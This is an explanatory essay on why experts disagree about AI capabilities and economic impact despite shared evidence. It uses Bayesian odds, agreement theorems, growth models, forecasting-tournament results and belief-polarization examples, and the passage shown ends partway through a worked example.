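# Why disagreement over AI capabilities persists when everyone sees the same evidence

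## The dispute over AI capabilities and how evidence should change a belief

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree about what AI systems can do now and how far and how fast they will advance. Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that companies train on large amounts of text and then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the scores. They also publish controlled trials, forecasts and, lately, mathematical proofs that the models found. Some people who read this evidence expect machines to outperform humans at nearly every kind of mental work within a few years, while others who read it think that is a fantasy.

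An enthusiast here is someone who rates AI's present or future capabilities higher than others who know the same results, and a skeptic is someone who rates them lower. Bayesian reasoning is the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a belief. Under fairly mild conditions, it brings people who see the same evidence to the same opinion, however far apart they started, which makes the split between enthusiasts and skeptics puzzling. To explain why they have not come to agree about AI, it helps to know exactly what they disagree about.

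### Four claims that people run together

The dispute over AI capabilities involves at least four questions. Performance is what current systems do, in tests and at work. Generality is whether their scores come from a broad ability to reason and learn or from something narrower, such as skill at reproducing patterns from the training text. Pace is how fast the systems will improve. Impact is how much they will change the economy, science and daily life, and how soon. Someone who denies generality has a reason to expect less impact, but answering one question doesn't settle the others. A narrow tool could still transform a profession, and people might be slow to adopt a very general one.

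AI performance is harder to dispute than it was a year ago. As of December 2026, AI systems write software, find security holes in it and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out part of the record. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon of the leading systems on certain software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. During 2026, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in common software. They also solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, with a proof that a computer has checked. In November,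 a mathematician at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, proved another of them, the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The research organization METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The systems are still erratic, and they fail half the time on tasks at their 50% time horizon.

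Dan Williams, a philosopher, accepts all of this and still calls himself a skeptic. He doubts a package of three predictions that he labels the "superintelligence perspective": that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, and that the world will change radically very soon after. He calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism", which requires a skeptic not to dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities rest on mechanisms no machine could ever reproduce. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, the policy researcher Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as responsible skeptics too. He also concedes that the forecasting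 record on capabilities seems to favor the enthusiasts. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Williams therefore agrees with the enthusiasts about performance, leaves generality open, and is a skeptic about pace and impact, where he thinks they are right about the direction of change but probably wrong about its speed and scale.

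Other skeptics focus on generality. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches human intelligence across the board, is mathematically impossible. Machine learning's guarantees hold only when the situations a system meets later come from the same statistical distribution as its training data. In their view, human intelligence and its surroundings keep producing situations that follow no fixed distribution, so no training set can represent them and nobody can ever obtain the mathematical models that a computer would need to run. They concede more about performance, though grudgingly. They complain of high error rates and of outages where companies deploy AI-written code, but they grant in a footnote that LLMs are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering when someone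 reviews the output carefully. They also document flaws in benchmarks at some length but accept that these would not prove their thesis. Their prediction that models will fail on material absent from their training text is hard to reconcile with a model producing a proof that no human had ever found.

The word "skeptic" seems unhelpful when these two positions are compared. Williams will not assume that machines are barred in principle from doing what brains do. Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, accept simulation in principle but hold that the necessary models will never be available in practice. If AI progress slowed sharply next year, both sides would feel confirmed, so the slowdown would not help decide between them.

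The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport fits neither group. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) denies that the leading companies can build superintelligent systems. He argues that nobody knows how to make such machines or whether they are possible, and that making LLMs larger will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea of models programming better versions of themselves as a story that futurists have been telling since the 1960s. But he thinks the attempt to build superintelligence can itself do damage, so a person can expect little of the technology and still worry about what its makers are doing.

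### Who the skeptics and enthusiasts are

Attempts to sort the participants usually begin with two camps, but people within each camp also disagree. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls the camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Transformationalists believe that AGI is near and will profoundly change society. The inventor Ray Kurzweil considers this inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers it likely. Skeptics are a looser group, divided over whether long-range forecasting makes sense at all. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks it does, but that Kurzweil has picked the wrong curve. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that anyone can say much that is meaningful so far ahead.

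For Fisher and Severini, the whole argument comes down to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether anyone could recognize it, what time frame suits predictions about technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stall. They think none of the three admits of scientific proof, and conclude that the dispute is mainly philosophical. For performance, and for pace over the next year or two, this seems too strong, because people can measure both. It is more convincing about the long run. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book. Kurzweil saw exponential growth in those data and Modis saw the middle stretch of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens. According to Kurzweil, they differ only over how long the flattening will take. (Modis's method has misfired too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet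 adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%; in the United States the figure is now about 92%.)

Doubts about AI's impact often come from economists. Fisher and Severini review work on bottlenecks, in which a slow-moving sector holds back every other sector that depends on it, and an estimate that research productivity has been halving roughly every 13 years. Someone persuaded by this work could watch AI master one field after another and still expect modest economic growth.

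Other skeptics are not making a forecast. In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided skeptics into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied with a list of eight groups, plus the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in a category of his own. Asking whether each group believes that AI is fake or worthless, he answered "no" for seven and "kind of" for one. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell doubted that LLMs could form abstractions and reason about new problems, though many in that group thought AGI achievable by other means. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender worried about the power of AI companies. Teachers feared that students would use AI to avoid the effort that learning requires, which assumes that AI can do the students' work. Some of these people may have changed their minds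 in the two years since, but skeptics' concerns are as varied as ever.

### Posterior odds, likelihood ratios and prior odds

A probability has to be about a definite claim, such as the claim that a certain AI model can handle unfamiliar programming problems as well as a professional. Suppose a skeptic gives this claim a 10% chance and an enthusiast gives it 90%. These are their priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing a new piece of evidence. Their posteriors are the probabilities they hold afterward.

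The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

or, writing H for the claim and E for the evidence,

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

A likelihood is how probable a result would be if a given claim were true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model passes a newly written test that it had a 60% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3. Chances of 6% and 2% would change belief by the same amount because their ratio is also 3.

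For the skeptic, odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. For the enthusiast, odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1, or about 96%. Both reasoned correctly and gave the same result the same weight, but they are still 71 percentage points apart. A gap that large after one test doesn't show that either of them is stubborn. If more results arrive, each with a ratio of 3, the probabilities change as follows.

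| Results seen | Skeptic | Enthusiast | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 80 |
| 1 | 25% | 96.4% | 71 |
| 2 | 50% | 98.8% | 49 |
| 4 | 90% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.9998% | under 0.02 |

Ten results multiply the odds by 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and the skeptic ends at odds of 6,561 to 1. The two people's odds still differ by a factor of 81, as they did at the start, but this no longer matters because close to certainty that factor makes only a very small difference in probability.

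Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, one pass doesn't change the probability of the next. Ten tests that share a defect therefore provide much weaker evidence than ten separate tests. Failures must also be given full weight. If the model had an 80% chance of failing when the claim is false and a 40% chance when it is true, a failure has a ratio of one half and would lower the skeptic's probability from 10% to about 5%.

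### Why one would expect agreement

Real evidence is mixed, but the skeptic and the enthusiast can still converge. If the claim is true, a typical set of ten tests has six passes and four failures. The passes multiply the odds by 729 and the failures divide them by 16, so the odds grow about 46-fold and the skeptic moves from 10% to 84%. If the claim is false, a typical set has two passes and eight failures, and the enthusiast drops from 90% to 24%. More tests move both people closer to the truth.

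The statistician Leonard Savage gave the general result in 1954. According to *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), a Bayesian who gives the truth a probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. Two people who see the same evidence will therefore end up agreeing. The paper singles out the condition that both people know how probable each result would be under each hypothesis, which means that they share their likelihoods. The skeptic and the enthusiast in the example above met this condition because both accepted the 60% and the 20%.

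David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a broader theorem in 1962, about forecasts of everything that two people will ever observe. Suppose both see the same growing stream of data, and neither gives a probability of exactly zero to anything the other considers possible. Then each must be certain that their forecasts will come arbitrarily close together, however far apart they start. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that probabilities of 99% and 1% for the same event satisfy the theorem's condition, while probabilities of one in a million and zero violate it. They also caution that the two people are certain only according to their own probabilities, and nothing else guarantees that their forecasts will converge.

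The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes. In a simulation from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online teaching text, a "skeptic" begins by expecting a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an "optimist" expects 89%. The coin's true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. But by Blackwell and Dubins's much stricter measure, the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any future event, the gap has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. A second pair in the same text never converges. One is sure that the coin's rate is 30% and the other is sure of 75%, so no number of tosses moves either of them. Taken at face value, Landgrebe and Smith's thesis implies a zero chance of AGI, which no evidence can raise because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

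Even when forecasts converge, people are agreeing about what they will observe, which Acemoglu and his coauthors stress is different from agreeing about the underlying state of the world. Two people could make identical predictions of next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how general an AI system's abilities are.

Savage, Blackwell and Dubins studied people who start with different priors and see the same evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann instead considered people who share a prior but see different evidence. He proved that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people reach it if they tell each other their probabilities and trust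 each other.

Aumann's illustration also uses a coin. Two people start with no opinion about its bias, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other gets tails and says 1/3. When they hear each other's numbers, both can work out that the tosses came up once each way, and both move to 1/2. If each instead makes four private tosses without knowing how many the other has made, three heads and a tail lead to 2/3 again, and one head and three tails to 1/3. Neither can tell how many tosses the other's number is based on, so they may still disagree after one exchange. By Aumann's theorem, if they keep announcing and revising their numbers, the numbers will eventually match, even though they never tell each other how their tosses came up.

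Aumann knew that people who respect one another keep disagreeing strongly. He took this as some evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that rational people must share a prior, since each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias in handling the facts.

Persistent disagreement is a gap between two people's beliefs that does not close as shared evidence accumulates, whether or not it widens. Polarization is a more specific event in which two people who disagree each move further toward their own side after seeing the same evidence. The skeptic and the enthusiast in the table never polarize, because they use the same likelihood ratio and so always move in the same direction. A person who gave the claim zero probability from the start would disagree with the enthusiast forever, and the gap would grow as the enthusiast moved from 90% toward 100%. This would not be polarization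 either, because only the enthusiast's belief would change.

Neither outcome proves that anyone has broken Bayes' rule. Nielsen and Stewart construct simple cases in which ideally rational people polarize on shared evidence. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can permanently polarize Bayesians on several issues at once, while each person's views across those issues become more consistent with one another. Something similar may help explain why many people's answers on performance, generality, pace and impact go together, even though the claims are separable.

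People who argue about AI share much of the same evidence, and most would hesitate to put the chance of anything at exactly zero, yet their beliefs have not converged. There may have been too little strong evidence so far to bring together people who started so far apart. Or they may assign different likelihoods to the same results, have ruled out more possibilities than they realize, or not trust one another's reports enough for Aumann's process to start. The explanation may differ from person to person.

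## Different starting beliefs and evidence too weak to overcome them

Economic growth is a good test of whether skeptics and enthusiasts started too far apart, because both sides have published numbers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, most of them for the coming decade. They range from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from a model built by the research group Epoch AI. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) divides such forecasters into two camps: economists, who almost uniformly expect AI to add less than 3% a year, and technologists, who expect much more. US growth has averaged roughly 2% a year over the past 150 years, according to *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). At that rate an economy doubles in 35 years, compared with less than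 three years at 30%.

The camps overlap. The economist Anton Korinek helped write one of the estimates below 3% and also a scenario in which growth reaches about 18% a year because machines take over all work within 20 years. Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an investor, built a model in which expected long-run growth is about 7%. Ege Erdil, lead author on the Epoch AI model, does not personally expect 30% growth in the next ten years. But some technologists do forecast very high growth themselves. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote of 30% or more.

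### Priors that have little to do with AI

The Asterisk essay explains the stalemate in Bayesian terms. Its author doubts that AI will make growth ten times faster, and has heard the same arguments about bottlenecks, slow adoption and the limits of intelligence since at least 2023. Each side finds its own arguments convincing but fails to persuade the other. According to the essay, people's priors come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI, and the arguments are too weak to shift them much. The author admits this is close to a tautology, since one could define a weak argument as one that fails to change minds. The explanation is informative only if the arguments also look weak when examined directly.

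Close colleagues can disagree too. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers on the same team compare their reasoning, and their timelines for milestones such as sustained growth above 5% differ by factors of two or three.

People often get a prior from a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar to the new one. Skeptics may add that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is correct under Bayes' rule, because lower prior odds take a larger likelihood ratio to overcome. But a claim is extraordinary only relative to some reference class. A forecast of 20% growth looks absurd against 150 years of steady 2% growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu preferred a longer record. Growth is much faster today than it was before the Industrial Revolution, and early farming societies probably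 grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them, so on this view large accelerations are something of a historical norm. He also pointed to the double-digit growth of several East Asian economies in the twentieth century. That seems a weaker precedent, because those countries could adopt technology that richer ones already had.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened, for someone who started with no idea how common it is. After n years without the event, the chance of seeing it at least once in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). The world economy grew by 15% in no known year. If the record begins with the Industrial Revolution, about 200 years ago, the rule gives a 28% chance of such a year between 2023 and 2100. If it begins with the first farmers, 10,000 years ago, the chance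 is 0.8%. Neither calculation uses any evidence about AI. The rule also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, while Besiroglu argues that it changes.

The same slogan can work against skeptics. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, recalls that many people dismissed human-level AI as armchair speculation and asked for clear empirical trends. He shares some of that caution but is no longer sure that it favors those who think human-level AI is far off. A skeptical commenter objected to one of the trends, the growth of AI companies' revenue, and asked whether narrow AI could also make a lot of money. If it could, high revenue is about equally probable whether or not the systems are general, so its likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. The objection is weaker when the question is AI's impact, because revenue partly measures how much the economy uses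 AI.

### Weak links and explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that economic growth could become explosive if AI systems can do people's work, because the economy could then expand its workforce by building more of them. More workers produce more output, some of which pays for still more workers, so the workforce could grow much faster than a human population can. Erdil and Besiroglu also weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

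Bottlenecks are the subject of the most detailed recent model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Every task is essential, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. In a simple version, total output Y depends on the output Y_i of each task as follows:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

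The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + ...). If ten tasks each have an output of 10, Y is 1. Making one task infinitely productive removes its term from the sum, and Y rises only to 1.11. Making nine of them infinitely productive raises Y to 10, the output of the one remaining task, which is the weak link.

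More generally, if tasks that make up a share s of all costs become infinitely productive, output grows by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI took over cognitive work worth a third of the economy and became infinitely productive at it, output would rise by a little under a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ. The same change would raise output by 50% if σ were 0.5, more than triple it if σ were 0.75, and make it infinite if σ were 1 or above.

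These are one-time gains. For growth to keep accelerating, machines must keep taking over tasks from people. The model includes a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines. The loop's outcome depends mainly on two assumptions.

One such belief is about whether people will always have to do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite productivity on the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 (at σ = 0.3), and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do every task, growth accelerates until, in the model, income becomes infinite at a finite date.

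The other assumption is how fast machines improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If AI continues that pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. If AI makes the whole economy behave like that industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

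In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero but never gets there. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback in a number, Φ. Growth settles at a finite rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. With their figures, and with x as the percentage by which the human share of tasks shrinks each year,

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43x) / 3

Private business has an x of about 1.7, which gives a Φ of about 1, while the computer industry has an x of 4, which gives a Φ of about 2. The formula's dividing line is at an x of roughly 1.75, barely above the historical estimate for private business. That estimate is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti got it by having ChatGPT list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in various years, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum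 estimate of machines' yearly advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

A skeptic and an enthusiast could both accept this model and keep their forecasts. The historical data favor slow growth only for someone who already believes that AI will resemble earlier automation. Waiting also wouldn't help much to settle whether machines can eventually do everything. In the private-business version of the model, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether or not people remain essential, so growth statistics from that period would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question.

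### How readers of the model kept their forecasts

Reactions to the paper fit this description. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers it a very reasonable account of past growth but doubts it will make enthusiasts reconsider. The model uses decades of data, whereas enthusiasts think the last few years have brought information that should change its basic parameters. It assumes a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, although companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. Because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, it can't represent AI speeding up AI research.

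Bayesian Investor, an enthusiast who found much of a talk by Jones sensible, responds to Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Jones's fastest scenario, in the version the blogger discusses, has growth of 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, largely because they think automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

Moll and Imas, both economists, reach the opposite conclusion from similar premises. They are "extremely bullish" on AI and think the explosion in capabilities has already begun. But they consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10–15 years than anything above 10%. Growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years. They have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They think double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation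 across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, enough buyers and investment, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value, and explosive technical progress from AI automating research.

Arguments of this form turn small differences in starting beliefs into large differences in conclusions. Suppose the five conditions are independent. Someone who gives each a 90% chance should give all five together 59%, while someone who gives each 60% should give all five 8%, despite thinking each one more likely than not. The conditions are probably linked, since AI that could automate research would also help to automate other work, and this narrows the gap. Economists who use the same formula can also reach very different estimates. Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and save 27% of labor costs on them, and concludes that productivity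 will rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Cunningham notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the research into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) offers a rival to the Asterisk explanation. It attributes the spread of forecasts to three specific assumptions, each with predictions that people can already test. The two explanations are partly compatible, because forecasters have to rely on their priors for assumptions no one has tested. They differ on how long the disagreement should last, since evidence may take decades to outweigh a lifetime of impressions but could refute a testable assumption within a few years.

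### A tournament that rewarded understanding the other side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (The experts were recruited from several fields of risk, including nuclear war and pandemics, although Asterisk calls them all AI experts.) One question was how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The organizers gave participants incentives to explain their reasoning clearly and showed them one another's arguments. They also rewarded participants for predicting the other group's answers, which is hard without understanding its best arguments.

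The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. In a follow-up project, 22 people studied each other's arguments for two months, and their views did not converge either.

A probability of 2.5% is odds of 1 to 39, so the median superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 39 to reach even odds. The median AI expert, at odds of 1 to 3, would need a ratio of only 3. Suppose that a good essay on explosive growth has a ratio of 1.2, meaning that an essay this persuasive is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading it should move the superforecaster from 2.5% to 3.0% and the AI expert from 25% to about 29%. To reach even odds, the superforecaster would need about 20 such essays and the expert about six, and each essay would have to add evidence independent of the others. Essays on this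 subject mostly repeat one another, so a superforecaster who read them all carefully and barely changed their estimate might have been reasoning well.

A ratio of 39 is realistic, since four independent test results with a ratio of 3 each would together exceed it. But in 2022 participants had few observations of that quality to exchange, at least about growth late in the century.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

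Other questions in the tournament had early deadlines, and 38 of the 172 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome on four tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

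| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. One can treat each group's forecasts as a theory of AI progress and use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly each result favors the experts' theory over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65. But they were far from independent, because general improvement in language models drove all of them. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the ratio is roughly between 2 and 4.

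Despite the experts' success on AI, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate across the resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable power was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right in that case. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and their views of long-term risks, so the scores so far are of little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100.

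How much the Olympiad medal should change a person's growth forecast depends on how closely they think the two are connected. Suppose that in 2022 someone put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 2.5% and the chance of the medal by 2025 at 2.3%. If they thought the medal had a 10% chance if explosive growth was coming, then by Bayes' rule their growth forecast should rise to 0.025 × 0.10 / 0.023, or about 11%, once the medal is won. If they thought the medal was equally likely whether or not explosive growth was coming, because weak links will hold the economy back however good machines become at mathematics, their forecast should stay at 2.5%.

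### Economists and AI experts on progress by 2030

From October 2025 to February 2026, researchers asked 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the general public about AI progress and its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports AI company employees separately from policy researchers, which makes five groups. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual US growth of 2.5%. Typical baseline forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

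On these medians, economists and AI experts differ little about either progress or its effects by 2030. The typical AI employee in the survey forecasts growth far below 15%. The forecasts in Cunningham's list vary widely partly because people who publish a growth forecast often do so when they have something striking to report. The forecasts also cover different scenarios and time frames, and medians hide the people at the extremes. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) reports that even Anthropic's economic scenarios have growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, and that the company labels the last one "extreme".

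The remaining dispute is mostly about AI's effects and how likely very large ones are. Jones and Tonetti, like Moll and Imas, take rapid AI progress seriously but conclude that it would produce modest growth, because growth also depends on everything else an economy needs. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, according to AI Tech Brief's *AI's economic reckoning*. Because the statement says only "may" and "could", someone who gives such a transformation a 2.5% chance and someone who gives it 25% could both sign in good conscience.

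### The limits of an explanation from priors

People who differ only in their priors move in the same direction when they see the same evidence. The tournament's results don't fit that pattern well. The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, which moved the odds from 1:19 to 1:39, as if the arguments had a likelihood ratio of about 0.49. The same ratio would have taken the median AI expert from 25% to 14%, but that median stayed at 25%. Group medians show only roughly how individuals changed their minds, since members may have moved in both directions and canceled out. Still, the two groups seem to have given the same arguments different weight, and a difference in priors can't explain that.

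Starting beliefs also lose their influence once strong evidence arrives. The Olympiad medal settled whether AI would win one, even for people who had given it almost no chance. Several years of 10% growth would settle much of the argument among economists. Different starting beliefs plausibly explain the gap over growth late in this century, because little decisive evidence about it can exist yet. They are a poorer explanation of disputes about what current AI systems can do, because researchers have published thousands of results on that question.

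## How one result can move two people in opposite directions

The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament seem to have given the same arguments different weight. Two people can differ more sharply than that, because one result can raise one person's confidence in a claim and lower the other's, even if both follow Bayes' rule. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, imagine that Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished. Alice and Bob see the board and agree that white is in the stronger position. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and becomes more confident that Jones is. They agree about the position and about what counts as good chess, and differ only over which color each player has.

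Jern and colleagues call this contrary updating. After two people, A and B, see the same data D, one person's belief in a hypothesis H rises and the other's falls:

[P_A(H | D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H | D) − P_B(H)] < 0

When one result moves two people in opposite directions, they may be moving toward each other or, if they polarize, further apart. Many psychologists have regarded polarization as a plain error. In 1982 Ross and Anderson wrote that it was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for using new evidence.

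### When opposite movement is impossible

Two people with the same likelihood ratio always move in the same direction, whatever their priors. They must have the same ratio if the result depends on nothing but the claim and they agree on how. Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper, reduce the proof to one line. With two possible hypotheses, contrary updating requires that

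[P_A(D | H) − P_A(D | not-H)] × [P_B(D | H) − P_B(D | not-H)] < 0

If A and B share their likelihoods, the two brackets are equal and the product is a square, which can't be negative.

The proof also shows that in this simple case, two people who follow Bayes' rule can't move toward each other. Mixed evidence can't raise a skeptic's estimate a little and lower an enthusiast's a little, as people often expect. The gap between them can still shrink while both move the same way.

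A third factor changes the picture if it affects the result by a route that doesn't run through the claim. In another of the 2014 paper's examples, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, and a test then shows high cholesterol. Both know that high cholesterol is most probable if the patient has Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or Disease 2 and high blood sugar. A doctor who expects low blood sugar will take the test as evidence for Disease 1, and one who expects high blood sugar will take it as evidence for Disease 2. Each doctor averages over the third factor, V, using their own probability for it. If V and H are independent,

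P(D | H) = P(D | H, V) × P(V) + P(D | H, not-V) × P(not-V)

Disagreement about some third factors doesn't move people in opposite directions. For example, a developer's research budget might affect how capable its model is. But if the budget affects test scores only through the model's capability, two people who disagree about the budget will still move in the same direction when they see a score.

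Jern and colleagues examined seven ways of connecting a claim, some data and one further factor, and found that in three of them the same data can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. To check that this didn't require carefully chosen numbers, they ran simulations with 20,000 random sets of probabilities each. The two simulated people moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials. Real situations are not random draws, so these figures don't measure how often people have good reason to polarize.

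### A score that drops when testers reword the problems

The following example, with invented numbers, applies this to AI. A model has scored well on a set of published problems. Testers reword the problems, and its score drops. The claim in dispute is that the model is a general reasoner. The alternative is that it is a memorizer, which succeeds by recognizing problems from its training text. An enthusiast about generality gives the claim 70% and a skeptic gives it 30%. The third factor is what the rewording did to the problems' difficulty. Both people accept these probabilities of a drop:

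| | General reasoner | Memorizer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording kept the difficulty equal | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rewording made the problems harder | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the testers completely reword the problems without making them harder. A general reasoner should still solve them, but a memorizer no longer recognizes them. In the second row, they keep most of the familiar text and add distracting details that don't change the answers. A general reasoner has more to work through and makes more mistakes, while a memorizer still recognizes each problem and gives the stored answer.

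The enthusiast thinks there is an 80% chance that the rewording made the problems harder, and therefore calculates:

P(drop | general reasoner) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

P(drop | memorizer) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28

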